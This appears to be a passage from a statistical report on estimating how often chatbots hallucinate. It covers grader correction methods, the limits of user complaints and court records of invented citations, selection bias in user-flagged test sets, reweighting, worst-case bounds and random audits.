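A developer that can have people read some of its traffic does not need to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately. It can use prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced as a way to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. For prevalence, the method takes the flagged share in the large sample and subtracts the grader's average excess over the human labels in the small one:

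estimated prevalence = flagged share in the large sample − (flagged share − human-labelled share in the small sample)

Suppose a grader flags 4.8% of 100,000 responses, and experts label a separate random sample of 1,000. The grader flags 48 of the 1,000. The experts reject 12 of these flags and find 6 cases that the grader missed, which leaves 42 real cases. The grader therefore overcounts by 6 per 1,000, or 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 4.8% − 0.6% = 4.2%, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The experts' labels alone would also give 4.2%, but with a margin of about 1.2 points. The experts would need to label about 2,200 responses to reduce that margin to 0.8 points.

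The gain comes from the grader and the experts disagreeing on only 18 responses. If the experts had rejected 30 flags and found 24 missed cases, the estimate would still be 4.2%, but its margin would grow to about 1.4 points, and the developer would then have done better to ignore the grader. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight of the grader's labels, so that an inaccurate grader has little influence on the result.

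Researchers disagree about which correction is better for model graders. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, and they find the same in simulations. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human-labelled responses have a different share of wrong answers from the rest.

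Both are right under their own assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that people label a random subset of the responses in question. If they label a specially built set instead, the result can be badly wrong. For example, a monitor with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 42.5% of a balanced validation set, although 50% of the set is deceptive. Prediction-powered inference would therefore add 7.5 points to any flagged share, turning 4.8% into 12.3%, while Rogan-Gladen would give the correct figure of 4.6%. A developer that can label a random sample of its own traffic should use prediction-powered inference, preferably the adjusted version. Someone who has only an existing validation set needs Rogan-Gladen, and has to assume that the grader's error rates are the same in traffic as in that set.

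Having the grader rate the same answer repeatedly does not replace human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) simulated graders that rated each item ten times and tended to repeat their mistakes. Taking the majority label left the estimated prevalence biased in every setting tested. With human labels for a tenth of the items, prediction-powered inference reduced the bias to at most one percentage point.

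A grader is also not always worth using. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate less variable than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. The strongest graders, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close, and on an easier benchmark even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

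If a company monitoring traffic continuously checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good, an ordinary margin of error becomes misleading. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers a method whose margins remain valid whenever the analyst stops. On a set of news headlines, 55% of them misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. An interval that wide would be of little use for a behaviour that occurs in 5% of responses.

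The second is that a grader's accuracy can change. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system for estimating how much content on a live platform breaks the rules. It attributes such changes to updates to the grading model, new kinds of content and changes of policy, and recommends continued checks against human judgement. The release of a new chatbot model is also a reason to check again, because its responses may differ from those used to validate the grader.

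All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose 10% of claims are false, but a grader marks 9% as false and hurried human reviewers mark only 6%. Prediction-powered inference will then move the estimate from 9% to 6%, further from the true rate. OpenAI interpreted its 75% agreement as a sign that the grader had found real errors that people missed. If that is right, using those people's labels to correct the grader's results would have made the estimate worse in the same way. The people who label the small sample therefore need more time or expertise than ordinary annotators. For questions about users' own lives or documents, they also need information that may not be in the log.

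## User feedback and error reports as evidence of hallucination

Users often have information that a grader lacks. Someone who asks about a clause in a lease has the lease, and someone who runs a program that a chatbot wrote soon finds out whether it works. Together, users also read far more answers than any team of annotators could. Their complaints can therefore provide evidence of real errors that is easy to collect, but the number of complaints depends on what users notice and bother to report, as well as on how often the model is wrong.

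### From an error to a report

An error leads to a report only if the user notices it and then reports it. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 10% of them are wrong. If users notice 20% of the errors and report 5% of those they notice, the developer receives

100,000 × 10% × 20% × 5% = 100 reports.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers and the developer receives 100 error reports. If users start to notice only 10% of errors, the developer receives 50 reports for the same number of wrong answers. This could happen if a new model writes more fluently or adds convincing details to its false answers. A developer who tracked only the reports would conclude that the error rate had halved.

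Very different error rates can produce the same number of reports:

| Answers that are wrong | Errors that users notice | Noticed errors that users report | Reports per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 10% | 100 |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 100 |
| 40% | 5% | 5% | 100 |

Users also report correct answers as errors. Someone who believes that Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity may complain when a chatbot corrects them. In the original example, if users report only one in every 1,000 correct answers, the 90,000 correct answers produce another 90 reports, for a total of 190. Nearly half of the reports are then mistaken.

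Mistaken reports make changes in the error rate harder to see. If the model improves so that only 5% of its answers are wrong, true reports fall to 50 and mistaken ones rise to 95, for a total of 145. If the model stays the same but users notice half as many errors, the total is 140, so a developer could hardly tell the two cases apart by counting reports.

### Which errors users notice

People usually ask for a fact because they do not know it, so they are poor judges of the answer. They are more likely to notice an error if the answer conflicts with something they already know or fails when they act on it. A programmer will probably notice if a program crashes, but a student may never discover that a date in a history essay is wrong.

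These differences affect which errors appear in the reports. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 wrong answers contain faulty code and the other 9,000 contain wrong names or dates. If users notice 90% of the coding errors and 2% of the rest, they notice 900 coding errors and 180 wrong names or dates. Coding errors would make up 10% of all errors but 83% of those that users could report.

To measure how many errors users notice, researchers must also find the ones users missed. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) cites an older sample that gives a rough idea. In 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019, annotators found 48 errors, but users gave feedback only 11 times. Even if each piece of feedback concerned a different error, users responded to at most 23% of them. The sample does not show whether users missed the other errors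 or noticed them and said nothing. That chatbot was also far weaker than current ones, so its errors may have been easier to spot.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found much more feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2023 log from a site for trying out models, than in the older sample. Excluding praise, which the older count did not include, they found 92 cases in 223 conversations, or about 41 per 100. The newer models were surely better, so a higher error rate is unlikely to explain the increase. The researchers suggest that people expect more from better models and talk to them more naturally. If so, complaints can increase even when models make fewer errors.

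### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

The simplest way to complain is to click a thumbs-down button, but the click does not show what the user disliked about the answer, which may have been false, too long, badly written or a refusal. A thumbs-down is useful as a label for hallucination only if someone checks the answer.

User ratings could make a model that hallucinates look better than one that abstains. Suppose 1,000 users each ask a question that neither of two models can answer correctly. The first model invents an answer every time. If 20% of users notice the error and 5% of those click thumbs-down, it receives 10 negative ratings. The second model abstains every time, so it makes no false statements, but all 1,000 users can see that they did not get an answer. If 5% of them click thumbs-down, it receives 50 negative ratings.

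It is less clear whether users punish models for declining. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* compares replies that led to written complaints, replies that led to praise and replies chosen at random. Each group has 1,000 replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1,000 from WildChat. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group and were no more common among replies that led to complaints than in the other groups. The researchers identified refusals by grouping replies with similar wording, so they may have counted some abstentions as well. They also studied only written feedback, and people may click a feedback button when they would not write a complaint.

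Praise is also unreliable evidence that a model behaved well. In both logs, the messages before praise were slightly more toxic than average. In some examples the researchers read, users congratulated a model for helping with something it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, some users did this to encourage the model to continue.

### Corrections in the next message

A written correction is more useful than a rating because it may explain what was wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked for such comments in 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with at least two user messages. They removed conversations that were offensive or not in English, and 77 of the remaining 223 contained feedback.

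| What the user did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for something missing from the answer | 24 |
| Objected and explained what was wrong | 18 |
| Objected without explaining | 13 |
| Praised the answer | 9 |

Only 31 of the 101 cases were objections, or about 14 per 100 conversations. Probably fewer than 31 were complaints about false statements, because some objections would concern a misunderstood request, as when a user writes "No, I wanted...". The count also excludes any users who received a false answer and left without replying, and about two thirds of the conversations in the log end after one reply.

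*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* gives a much higher figure. The researchers labelled every message after the first in 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. The sample is small, and their definition of feedback includes things like requests to the model to label a chart's axis. An ordinary conversation in which someone improves a draft step by step could therefore count as a series of complaints.

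A million conversations are too many to read by hand, so both teams used models to find feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran theirs on all the longer conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and extracted 173,859 examples. When they compared its results with their own labels, only 43% of the passages it picked out were correct, and it found 58% of the real cases. It also never used the label for objections without an explanation, such as "That's incorrect". The model in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* was right more often (61%) but found only 36% of the feedback. Counts from either model would need the kind of correction that the previous section described for graders.

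Even a genuine complaint may apply only to the person who made it. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The recipe was not wrong for other people. The researchers had a model judge whether each complaint in a set of real conversations would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A person who reviewed 165 of these judgements agreed with 86% of them.

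This suggests having a model screen the complaints, but users sometimes catch errors that models miss. In one experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers. For example, they removed the condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts from a database, so that it would delete every account. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the answers. It fixed 86% of the planted errors without help and 96% when it also received a simulated user's complaint.

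For cases in which only the version written with the complaint fixed the error, the researchers asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which version was better. With planted errors, it chose the corrected version 55% of the time and otherwise preferred the faulty version or called a tie. With complaints from real conversations, it chose the corrected version only 34% of the time. The 34% figure is less reliable, because the method for deciding whether an answer had been fixed agreed poorly with human judgement on real conversations (kappa = 0.24). But the planted-error result alone suggests that a developer who discards every complaint a model grader rejects may lose reports of real errors that the grader missed.

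### App-store reviews

Outside researchers can also read the complaints that people post in public. Massenon, Gambo and colleagues (2025), in *My AI is Lying to Me*, collected 3 million reviews of 90 mobile apps with AI features, written between 2022 and 2024. About 350,000 of them mentioned AI, and about 20,000 of those contained phrases such as "wrong info" or "made up". Two researchers read 1,000 of the 20,000 and confirmed that 350 described a hallucination.

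Massenon and colleagues report that 1.75% of 20,000 app reviews (350) were reports of hallucination. But they had read only 1,000 of those reviews, so the share they confirmed was 35%. Whether that share applies to the other 19,000 depends on how they chose the 1,000. The paper describes the sample both as a random draw within each category of app and as the 1,000 reviews that scored highest on a formula for finding hallucination reports. A random draw would imply about 7,000 such reports among the 20,000. If they took the highest scores, the total is probably lower and could be little more than 350.

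The formula also gave extra points for negative language and low star ratings. Massenon and colleagues found that reviews reporting hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI, and they treat this as evidence that hallucinations make users dissatisfied. This is probably true, but if they used the formula to choose the reviews, the formula's preference for low ratings produced part of the difference.

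The study defines hallucination more broadly than this report does, including pictures of dogs with five legs and chatbots that repeat a word endlessly. False information made up 38% of the confirmed reports and invented information 15%, together about 185 reviews.

Even a correct count would give the share of reviews that mention a hallucination, not the share of answers that contain one, because a single review may cover a year of use or one bad afternoon. Reviewers can also complain only about errors they noticed, since someone who believed a false answer would have no reason to mention it. One example in the paper is a travel app that called Paris the capital of England, an error most travellers would spot.

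### Invented citations in court

Unlike ratings and corrections, which record errors that users noticed, court records contain errors that users missed and someone else caught. For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for earlier decisions that support an argument, does not notice that some are invented, and files them with the court. The opposing lawyer or the judge then looks up the decisions and cannot find the invented ones.

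The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury case against an airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000.

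*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, collects decisions from around the world in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It is not meant to track every fake citation. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Coverage of the United States is especially strong because its court information is more accessible, so case counts by country are a poor guide to where lawyers make the most errors.

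Willison (2025) observed when the database was new that these are cases in which a lawyer "was caught in the act". A case enters the database only if the chatbot invents something, the user files it, somebody notices, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds the decision. The count therefore depends on all five steps.

This makes the recent trend hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and he may be right. But lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, or judges may have stopped commenting on every invented case, and either would reduce the count even if chatbots invented cases as often as before.

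Some of the fall may also come from delays in adding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. Adding the first quarter and about half of the second gives roughly 1,630 cases decided by mid-May. But the database contained only 1,455 on 17 May, so Charlotin must have added about 175 of them later. Recent quarters are probably the least complete, so the fall from 462 to 376 could shrink as he finds more cases.

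The same database has also supported the opposite conclusion. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the problem as accelerating, because the database had 574 American cases from the first half of 2026, compared with 526 from all of 2025. Both descriptions can be correct, since courts recorded many more cases in early 2026 than a year before, and the number may have fallen since.

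The mix of recorded errors also depends on which kinds people can catch. Legal Reader cites an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute that a case does not exist, but they have to read the decision to find out that a filing misdescribes a real one. Misdescribed cases are therefore probably a larger share of all errors than of recorded ones. If chatbots start to invent fewer cases and misdescribe more, the number of recorded errors could fall faster than the actual number.

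Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of the recorded cases involve people who represent themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, puts their share at 64% of his 100 British entries, compared with 18% for lawyers. He warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, since that would require knowing how many people in each group used AI and how closely courts checked their filings. His list also includes suspected and disputed cases, and he stresses that an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. Some entries may be mistaken reports of hallucination, in which a person copied a citation wrongly, for example.

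Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". That is a fair description of what courts see, but court cases reveal little about how often chatbots hallucinate when people ask them about law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research tools that look up documents before answering. Even at the lower rate, a tool that answered a million legal questions would give 170,000 answers containing a hallucination. Lawyers would catch some of these, and many others would never reach a court filing.

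### Test sets built from users' complaints

OpenAI collects conversations in which users reported a factual error, removes personal details and has newer models answer the same prompts. This report calls such a collection a user-flagged set. Because every model answers the same prompts, changes in how many errors users notice or report don't affect the comparison.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it announced that the model's claims on such a set were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses 18% less likely to contain any error. It has published similar comparisons for two Instant models, which handle everyday conversations in ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced the first model in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026). The figures below for that model come from eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, and those for GPT-5.5 Instant come from OpenAI's own announcement.

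| New model | Compared with | Fall in errors, user-flagged set | Fall in errors, high-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | Earlier models | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web search | Earlier models | 9.6% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | 33% (claims), 18% (responses) | not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% | 52.5% |

The high-stakes prompts concern subjects such as medicine, law and finance. All the figures are relative, so they do not show how often any model was wrong. A fall of 33% could mean that wrong claims fell from 30% of all claims to 20%, or from 3% to 2%.

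The two figures for GPT-5.4 differ by more than one might expect, possibly because its answers are longer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the model's answers to a set of health questions were about 24% longer than GPT-5.2's. If its answers to the flagged prompts also contained 24% more claims, a 33% fall in the error rate per claim would mean only about 17% fewer false claims per response. Many of the older model's responses may also have contained several errors, so that removing a third of the errors left most of those responses with at least one.

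### Why a user-flagged set can favour a new model

A model can seem to improve when a tester reruns it on its own failures. The tester can avoid this problem by rerunning both the old and new models and comparing their fresh answers. But the test set can still favour the new model, because the prompts come from users' reports of the old model's errors.

Suppose the old model has a 2% chance of error on half of all prompts and an 18% chance on the other half, so that it is wrong 10% of the time overall. Of every 1,000 prompts, it will fail on about 10 of the 500 easier ones and 90 of the 500 riskier ones. If users report these failures, the set is 10% easier prompts and 90% riskier ones. When the old model answers them again, its error rate is

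10% × 2% + 90% × 18% = 16.4%.

Now suppose the new model is also wrong 10% of the time overall, but its errors are unrelated to the old model's. The set is no harder for the new model than other prompts, so it fails on 10% of the set. It appears to have cut errors by 39%, although it is no more accurate than the old model.

In practice, two models from one company probably share many weak spots, because the company trains them in similar ways and some questions are hard for any model. The bias is smaller the more they share:

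| Prompts risky for the old model that are also risky for the new one | New model's error rate on the set | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (unrelated weak spots) | 10.0% | 39% |
| 75% | 13.2% | 20% |
| 100% (same weak spots) | 16.4% | none |

A worse model can look better on the flagged set. If the new model were wrong 12% of the time, again with errors unrelated to the old model's, it would make 20% more errors than the old model overall but 27% fewer on the flagged set.

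Mistaken reports reduce the bias because they add prompts that the old model answered correctly. If half the reports were mistaken, the old model's error rate on the set would be about 12.8%, and the equally accurate new model would seem to have improved by 22%.

The size of the bias in OpenAI's figures also depends on which model gave the flagged answers. If GPT-5.2 gave them, the set would favour GPT-5.4, as described above. If a much older model gave them, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would both be tested on another model's failures, and most of the bias could disappear. OpenAI did not identify the model in its announcement. It described the conversations used for GPT-5.5 Instant as "especially challenging", which may mean that it filtered them further. If it kept only those on which its recent models still failed, the bias would grow.

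The high-stakes results are weak evidence that the bias is modest. Both Instant models improved less on the flagged conversations than on the high-stakes prompts, and a large bias in the flagged set would tend to produce the reverse. The evidence is weak because the two sets cover different subjects and the high-stakes set may have its own selection effect.

Training could also give a new model an advantage. OpenAI says that GPT-5.3 Instant reflects user feedback on matters such as tone and relevance. If the company also uses complaints about factual errors to decide what to fix, new models will improve most on the kinds of error that users report. Other errors, including those that users don't notice, may fall by less.

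In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI roughly corrects for the same kind of selection. Its test of gender bias uses prompts that often drew biased answers from the older GPT-4o-mini, so it divides the result by 10 to estimate the bias in ordinary use. This assumes the prompts are about ten times harder than ordinary ones for every model. If they were only five times harder for a new model with different weak spots, dividing by 10 would make that model look half as biased as it is.

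A developer could remove much of the bias by collecting complaints about both models. It could randomly assign half of its users to the old model and half to the new one, then test both models on the prompts flagged in each group. In the example of two equally accurate models with unrelated weak spots, each would fail on 16.4% of the prompts from its own users and 10% of those from the other group. With equal numbers of prompts from each group, both would average 13.2%, so neither would appear more accurate.

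### From a complaint to a rate

One confirmed complaint is enough to show that a failure happens in real use. *Mata v. Avianca* showed that ChatGPT could invent court decisions and then write their full text, and people could start warning lawyers without knowing how often this happened. Test makers can also write new questions from such cases, as OpenAI did when it reproduced failures with broken tools and missing images.

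Several confirmed complaints about the same subject give a developer reason to test the chatbot on it. Suppose a developer verifies 40 reports that a chatbot gave the wrong dose of a particular medicine. The reports do not show whether the chatbot is wrong in 1% of its answers about that medicine or 30%. They also do not show that it is more accurate about a medicine nobody has complained about, since patients may be less able to recognise a wrong dose of that one. To estimate the error rates, the developer would need pharmacists to check a random sample of answers about each medicine, including answers that drew no complaint.

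## Correcting for the cases that are not seen

Tests contain too many hard questions, and logs and complaints leave out most conversations. Pollsters and survey statisticians have long had similar problems. If every kind of case appears in the data but in the wrong proportions, an analyst can reweight the cases. If some kinds are missing, the analyst can work out how much the missing cases could change the result, make an assumption about them, or collect better data.

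### Reweighting a test to match traffic

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 50% of obscure questions and 10% of common ones. On a test with 80% obscure questions and 20% common ones, its error rate is 0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%. If only 5% of the questions in real use are obscure, its error rate there is 0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 10% = 12%.

To get from 42% to 12%, an analyst weights each test question by its type's share of traffic divided by its type's share of the test. An obscure question gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625 and a common one gets 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so one common question counts as much as 76 obscure ones.

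Herman Kahn and Andrew Marshall discussed this idea in 1953 as "importance sampling", in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*. A computer simulation can produce the most informative cases more often than they would really occur, and then give each one less weight. In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), Hidetoshi Shimodaira applied similar weights to statistical models that are fitted to one mix of inputs and used on another.

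For language models, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* proposes weighting a benchmark's score for each subject by that subject's share in usage logs. It is hard to find usage shares that match the benchmark's categories. OpenAI's usage study, for example, separates requests for information from requests for writing, but not requests for obscure facts from requests for common ones.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) aims to predict a model's score on one set of coding problems from its results on another. It uses neural networks to estimate how likely a prompt is to appear in each set, then weights the prompt by the ratio of the two likelihoods, without using categories.

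Reweighting can also raise an error rate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* treats a model's knowledge as points scattered along a line and assumes that the model is less certain about questions in wide gaps between points. A test with one question per gap counts narrow and wide gaps equally, but users' questions fall into wide gaps more often. With two gaps of width 1 and 3, the average uncertainty is proportional to (1 + 3) / 2 = 2 on the test and to ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 3 = 2.5 for users. If the points are scattered completely at random, the average uncertainty is twice as high for users as on the test.

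The choice of weights can change which system ranks first, as *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) notes in comparing four programs that choose which model handles a request. Reports of a reweighted ranking should therefore include the weights.

### Effective sample size

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted questions can dominate it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

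effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If the test above has 1,000 questions, the 800 obscure ones have a total weight of 50 and the 200 common ones a total weight of 950. The squared weights add up to about 4,516, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 4,516, or about 221. A random sample of 1,000 questions from traffic would estimate the 12% error rate to within about 2.0 percentage points, compared with about 4.3 points for an effective sample of 221.

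The formula is approximate. The University of Michigan's *Loss in Precision of Estimate Due to Weighting in Household Surveys* gives an equivalent version and notes that it assumes the weights are unrelated to what the survey measures. Here they are related, since the model gets more of the lightly weighted questions wrong. Calculating the margin directly gives 4.0 points, the same as for a random sample of about 260 questions.

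Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 common questions. A test with 200 obscure questions and 800 common ones would have reduced the margin to 2.0 points. Test makers therefore need many common questions to estimate a rate in traffic, though they tend to discard them.

A low effective sample size doesn't justify leaving the results unweighted. Little and Vartivarian point out in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* that this kind of formula measures only the precision lost, not the bias that weighting removes. The unweighted 42% has a margin of error of about 3 points, but it is 30 points from the rate in traffic.

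### Where reweighting fails

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates scores weighted to match deployment. This requires that every type of prompt in deployment also occur in the test, and that the model perform equally well on a given type in both.

The first condition fails if, say, 10% of traffic consists of questions about attached files and the test has none. Reweighting can't correct for this because the test has no file questions to weight. If the 12% estimate applies to the other 90% of traffic, the overall error rate could be from 10.8%, if the model answers every file question correctly, to 20.8%, if it gets them all wrong.

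A test that looks broad can still miss some types of query. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two safety tests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. The paper concludes that passing such a test is no evidence of how a model will behave in deployment unless one assumes some link between the two. It also cautions that the test prompts could still resemble real attacks, which would be rare in a sample of ordinary queries.

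The second condition fails when questions of the same type are harder in the test than in traffic. How much this changes the overall rate depends on the type. If the model is wrong on 20% of users' obscure questions, instead of 50%, the overall rate is 10.5%, close to the estimate of 12%. But if it is wrong on 3% of their common questions, instead of 10%, the overall rate is 5.4%, less than half the estimate.

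Difficulty labels can help. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote test questions in different styles, but the rewriting could fail more often for hard questions, leaving too many easy ones. The paper grouped the original questions by a set of models' average score, then weighted the rewritten questions so that each group had its original share. This was possible because every original question had been scored. Doing the same for chatbot traffic would require graded answers to a random sample of users' questions, which would already give the error rate without reweighting. The grouping might still be useful for the next model if users kept asking similar questions.

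Weights also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from changes to the product's standing instructions, but the researchers suggest that the most recent traffic may be the best guide.

### Worst-case bounds

Reweighting cannot correct for conversations that nobody can examine, such as those of users who do not share their data. But the error rate in those conversations must be between 0% and 100%, which limits how much they can change the overall rate.

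Suppose a company can study 80% of its conversations, and 5% of those contain an error. These conversations contribute 0.80 × 5% = 4 percentage points to the overall error rate. The other 20% add between 0 points, if none contain an error, and 20 points, if all do. The overall error rate is therefore between 4% and 24%.

The economist Charles Manski introduced this kind of bound to the study of selection effects. *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (Manski, 1988) applies it to a survey of 106 homeless men in Minneapolis. Six months after the first interviews, the interviewers could find only 64 of the men, of whom 21 had a home. The share of the original group that had found a home was therefore between 20%, if all 42 missing men were still homeless, and 59%, if all 42 had found one. The gap between the bounds always equals the missing share, here about 40%, so a larger survey with the same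 share missing would not narrow it.

The company could not have chosen to study the 20% of conversations in its case. Conversations that it could have chosen but left out at random do not need worst-case bounds, because the random sample represents them to within an ordinary margin of error.

The bounds are nearly useless when most of the data are missing. If users rate 1% of answers, the ratings alone can only narrow the share of all answers that users would have rated badly to a range 99 percentage points wide. A public log such as WildChat contains a tiny fraction of all chatbot traffic, so it rules out almost nothing about the rest.

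Comparing two models is harder still, because the uncertainties about each add up. Suppose 20% of each model's conversations are hidden, and errors appear in 5% of the old model's visible conversations and 3% of the new model's. The old model's overall error rate is then between 4% and 24%, and the new model's is between 2.4% and 22.4%. The new model could therefore be from 21.6 percentage points better to 18.4 points worse. *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) applies bounds of this kind to comparisons between ranking systems.

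It can be more informative to calculate how high the new model's error rate in hidden conversations would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If the old model errs in 5% of its hidden conversations, the same as its visible rate, the new model is worse overall only if it errs in more than 13% of its own hidden conversations, over four times its visible rate. A developer who finds that implausible can reasonably believe that the new model is better.

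### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

An assumption about the hidden conversations can narrow the range a great deal. These are the results for the company that can see 80% of its conversations:

| Assumption about the hidden 20% | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 24% |
| They contain errors at least as often as the visible ones | 5% to 24% |
| They contain errors at most three times as often | 4% to 7% |
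| Both of the above | 5% to 7% |
| They contain errors exactly as often | 5% |

Analysts most often make the last assumption, usually without saying so. Government statisticians do something similar when people don't answer a survey. They usually apply weights or fill in missing answers as if non-response were random among otherwise similar people, according to Manski's *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse* (2016). His *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) sets out a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He also shows that the visible data can never refute the assumption that missing cases resemble similar visible ones, so the company can test it only by looking at some of the hidden conversations.

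It could ask a random sample of the users who had opted out for permission to check one conversation each. If 60% agreed, only 8% of all conversations would remain unrepresented. If 10% of the newly checked conversations contained an error, the overall rate would be between 5.2% and 13.2%, apart from sampling error, whatever the rate in the unrepresented 8%. A rate of 10% would also be evidence against the assumption that hidden and visible conversations contain errors equally often.

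Weaker checks need no new permissions. To test whether hidden conversations contain more errors, the company could see whether its model does worse on subjects people tend to keep private, such as illness or debt. To test the limit of three times, it could look at conversations that users shared before opting out, if its terms allow that. This would show whether those users are unusual, but not whether they ask different questions after opting out.

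An analyst who plans to reweight the visible conversations to represent the hidden ones can first test the method on a group whose error rate is known. For example, the company could set aside all conversations from paying users, predict their error rate by reweighting everyone else's conversations, and compare the prediction with the actual rate. If the prediction is wrong by a factor of two, a prediction for the hidden users deserves little trust. An accurate prediction is encouraging but less conclusive than a bad one, because paying users, unlike the hidden users, did not choose to be hidden.

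User ratings require an assumption about who responds. Suppose 1,000 conversations about cooking produce 20 thumbs-up ratings and 30 thumbs-down. Two very different situations fit these numbers:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 5% | 20 | 30 |
| 800 | 2.5% | 15% | 20 | 30 |

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Each topic has three unknowns (the share of good answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users) but only two counts from which to estimate them. A common solution is to calculate the share of positive ratings within each topic and weight topics by their share of traffic. This corrects for topics that attract unusually many ratings, but it assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same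 topic are equally likely to respond. Here it would give 40% satisfaction even if the truth were 80%. The company could test the assumption by asking a random group of users directly.

### Random audits

The most direct way to avoid a selection effect is to have experts check a random sample of replies, whether or not anybody complained about them. Estimating a 5% error rate to within 1 percentage point takes about 1,800 replies. If each takes 15 minutes to check, that is about 450 hours, or eleven weeks of full-time work for one person. If an error occurs in one reply in 1,000, finding 100 cases would take about 100,000 replies and 25,000 hours of checking.

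The audit must include replies that no grader flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on using labels from language models in statistical research, recommends that people read both flagged and unflagged cases without knowing the outcome under study. Reading only the flagged cases would reveal false alarms but not the cases the model missed.

An audit of difficult cases can also give a misleading picture of ordinary ones. In one part of *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer's labels had 67% precision on 81 hard cases but 96% (23 out of 24) in a representative sample. The second sample is small, but the gap is large enough to show that auditors should report how they chose their cases along with their results.

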